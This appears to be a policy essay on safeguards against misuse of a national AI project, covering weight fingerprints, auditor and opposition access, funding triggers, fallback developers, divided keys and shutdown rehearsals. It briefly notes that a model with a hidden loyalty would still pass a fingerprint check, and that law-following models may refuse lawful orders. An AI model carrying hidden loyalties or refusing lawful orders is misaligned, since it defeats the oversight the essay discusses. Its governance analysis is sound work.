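Forethought suggests recording a digital fingerprint of a model's weights immediately after training, to help detect secret changes. A program called a hash function turns the file of weights into a short string of characters. The same file always produces the same string, but changing even one number produces a completely different one. Nobody can reconstruct the weights from the fingerprint, so a project could give copies of the fingerprint to a court, Congress and an outside auditor without adding to the risk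 of theft.

An auditor would later compute the fingerprint again and compare it with the original. A difference would show that someone had changed the file. Legitimate updates also change the fingerprint, so each approved version would need its own, with a record of who had approved it. The check would take little time, even in an emergency.

Software companies have used file fingerprints for decades to show that a download is genuine. A fingerprint can't show whether a model was trustworthy to begin with, because a model with a hidden loyalty also has a valid one. The auditor also has to check the model that is running, because a dishonest official could present the approved file while the agency used another.

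A new president could find undeclared exact copies by searching government networks for files that match the recorded fingerprints. But an official could hide a copy by changing one number in it, so the search would be more likely to find copies that officials forgot to declare than copies they hid deliberately.

### Letting opponents and auditors look

Fingerprints and published rules are useful only to people who can check them. Forethought wants several legislators from every major party, along with officials and outside experts, to know what a project's models can do, who uses them and how much computing power each use takes. Independent auditors would see enough to confirm that this information was true and that any redactions were justified.

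Rosenbacke and colleagues add that a government may classify the contents of a decision record but should never hide its existence. A national project could keep a register of every model it had trained, every approved copy and the official responsible for each. If the opposition won the next election, some of its legislators would already know which models and copies the new president would inherit.

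Members of Congress had this kind of access through the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, but the committee came to promote the industry it oversaw. Rotating the members might help prevent this. Courts could use the same records to decide whether a particular search or use was legal, but usually only after someone had brought a case.

Auditors would be vulnerable to dismissal if they worked for the president. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests a special inspector general for the project, but Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general in January 2025. Congress could instead use the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending and whose head only Congress can remove. In *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986), the Supreme Court ruled that this official can't exercise executive power, so the office could inspect and report on the project but couldn't order it to stop.

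A president could still shut the inspectors out. Congress could discourage this by writing into the law that the project's funding stops if inspectors haven't seen the register for, say, 60 days. The president would then have to choose between restoring access and spending money illegally. Officials who signed the payments could face prosecution under a later government, unless the president had pardoned them.

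### Keeping someone able to take over

If a new government closed a national AI project, hospitals and the armed forces would still need models, so other suppliers would have to be ready. Forethought wants the military to use AI from several independent developers, and those developers could also serve as a fallback.

Outside developers would need researchers and chips as well as a legal right to exist. A developer without either would soon be offering an old model. A law that created a national project could reserve part of the chip supply for at least two outside developers and forbid the project from drafting their staff. The country would then have more sites to guard against theft, and would lose some of the speed it hoped to gain by merging everyone's computers.

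The Pentagon's replacement of Claude shows that a government with several suppliers can switch between them within months. Nobody has tested whether private developers could replace a government project. A worse future president could also use compulsory contracts to absorb those developers. They would be most useful before that happened, because the opposition and the press would have models nearly as good as the president's.

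### What governments and developers have tried

Most of these designs have a record in some other field. None has faced a government that held a country's only frontier model.

| Design | Worse successor | Leader who won't leave | Real emergency | Record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expiry date | Has to ask for more time | Weak if Congress complies | Power may lapse at a bad moment | Tried in emergency laws |
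| Board with binding powers | Can probably dismiss members | Voting rules may make further work illegal | May be slow or short of members | Tried for nuclear power; independence now doubtful |
| Divided keys | Strong if the president can't replace holders | Weak once the model is running | Can block a justified action | Tried for other secrets; only on paper for a state AI project |
| Law-following models | Successor can retrain them | May refuse clearly illegal orders | May refuse lawful orders | Refusals tried; rules against coups mostly on paper |
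| Published rules | Reveal open changes | Give the public a warning | Cause little delay | Some developers publish them |
| Fingerprints | Reveal altered weights | Can't stop their use | Cause little delay | Tried for software; on paper as a check on rulers |
| Access for opponents and auditors | Reveals misuse early | Leader may cut it off | May risk leaks | Tried for nuclear secrets |
| Private fallback | Successor may absorb it | Gives opponents comparable tools | Helps if one supplier fails | Tried by the Pentagon; never after a state monopoly |

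Developers have tried a simple form of divided keys. Since 2025, Anthropic has required two people to authorise access to some of its weights. Both people work for the company, so the rule protects much better against a rogue employee than against the company's leaders.

The designs cover some of one another's weaknesses. Keys make retraining harder, fingerprints show whether someone has retrained a model anyway, and opposition legislators can tell the public. But several would fail together if one person appointed the board, the key holders and the auditors. Forethought warns that a leader can more easily justify removing safeguards that slow the work, so designers should make safeguards as quick and easy to use as they can.

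Rosenbacke and colleagues argue that a stop nobody has used or tested is "a claim, not a fact". They cite Switzerland's financial regulator, which used many of its broad powers over the bank Credit Suisse, but not the strongest, before the bank collapsed in 2023. A national AI project could rehearse its own shutdown once a year. The key holders would withhold approval, engineers would shut down one data centre, and a private developer would serve its users for a week while auditors looked for copies of the model that were still running. The rehearsal would cost money and interrupt useful work. It couldn't test what would happen if a president ordered the engineers to ignore the key holders, but it would show whether the engineers knew how to shut the system down and whose orders the law required them to follow.
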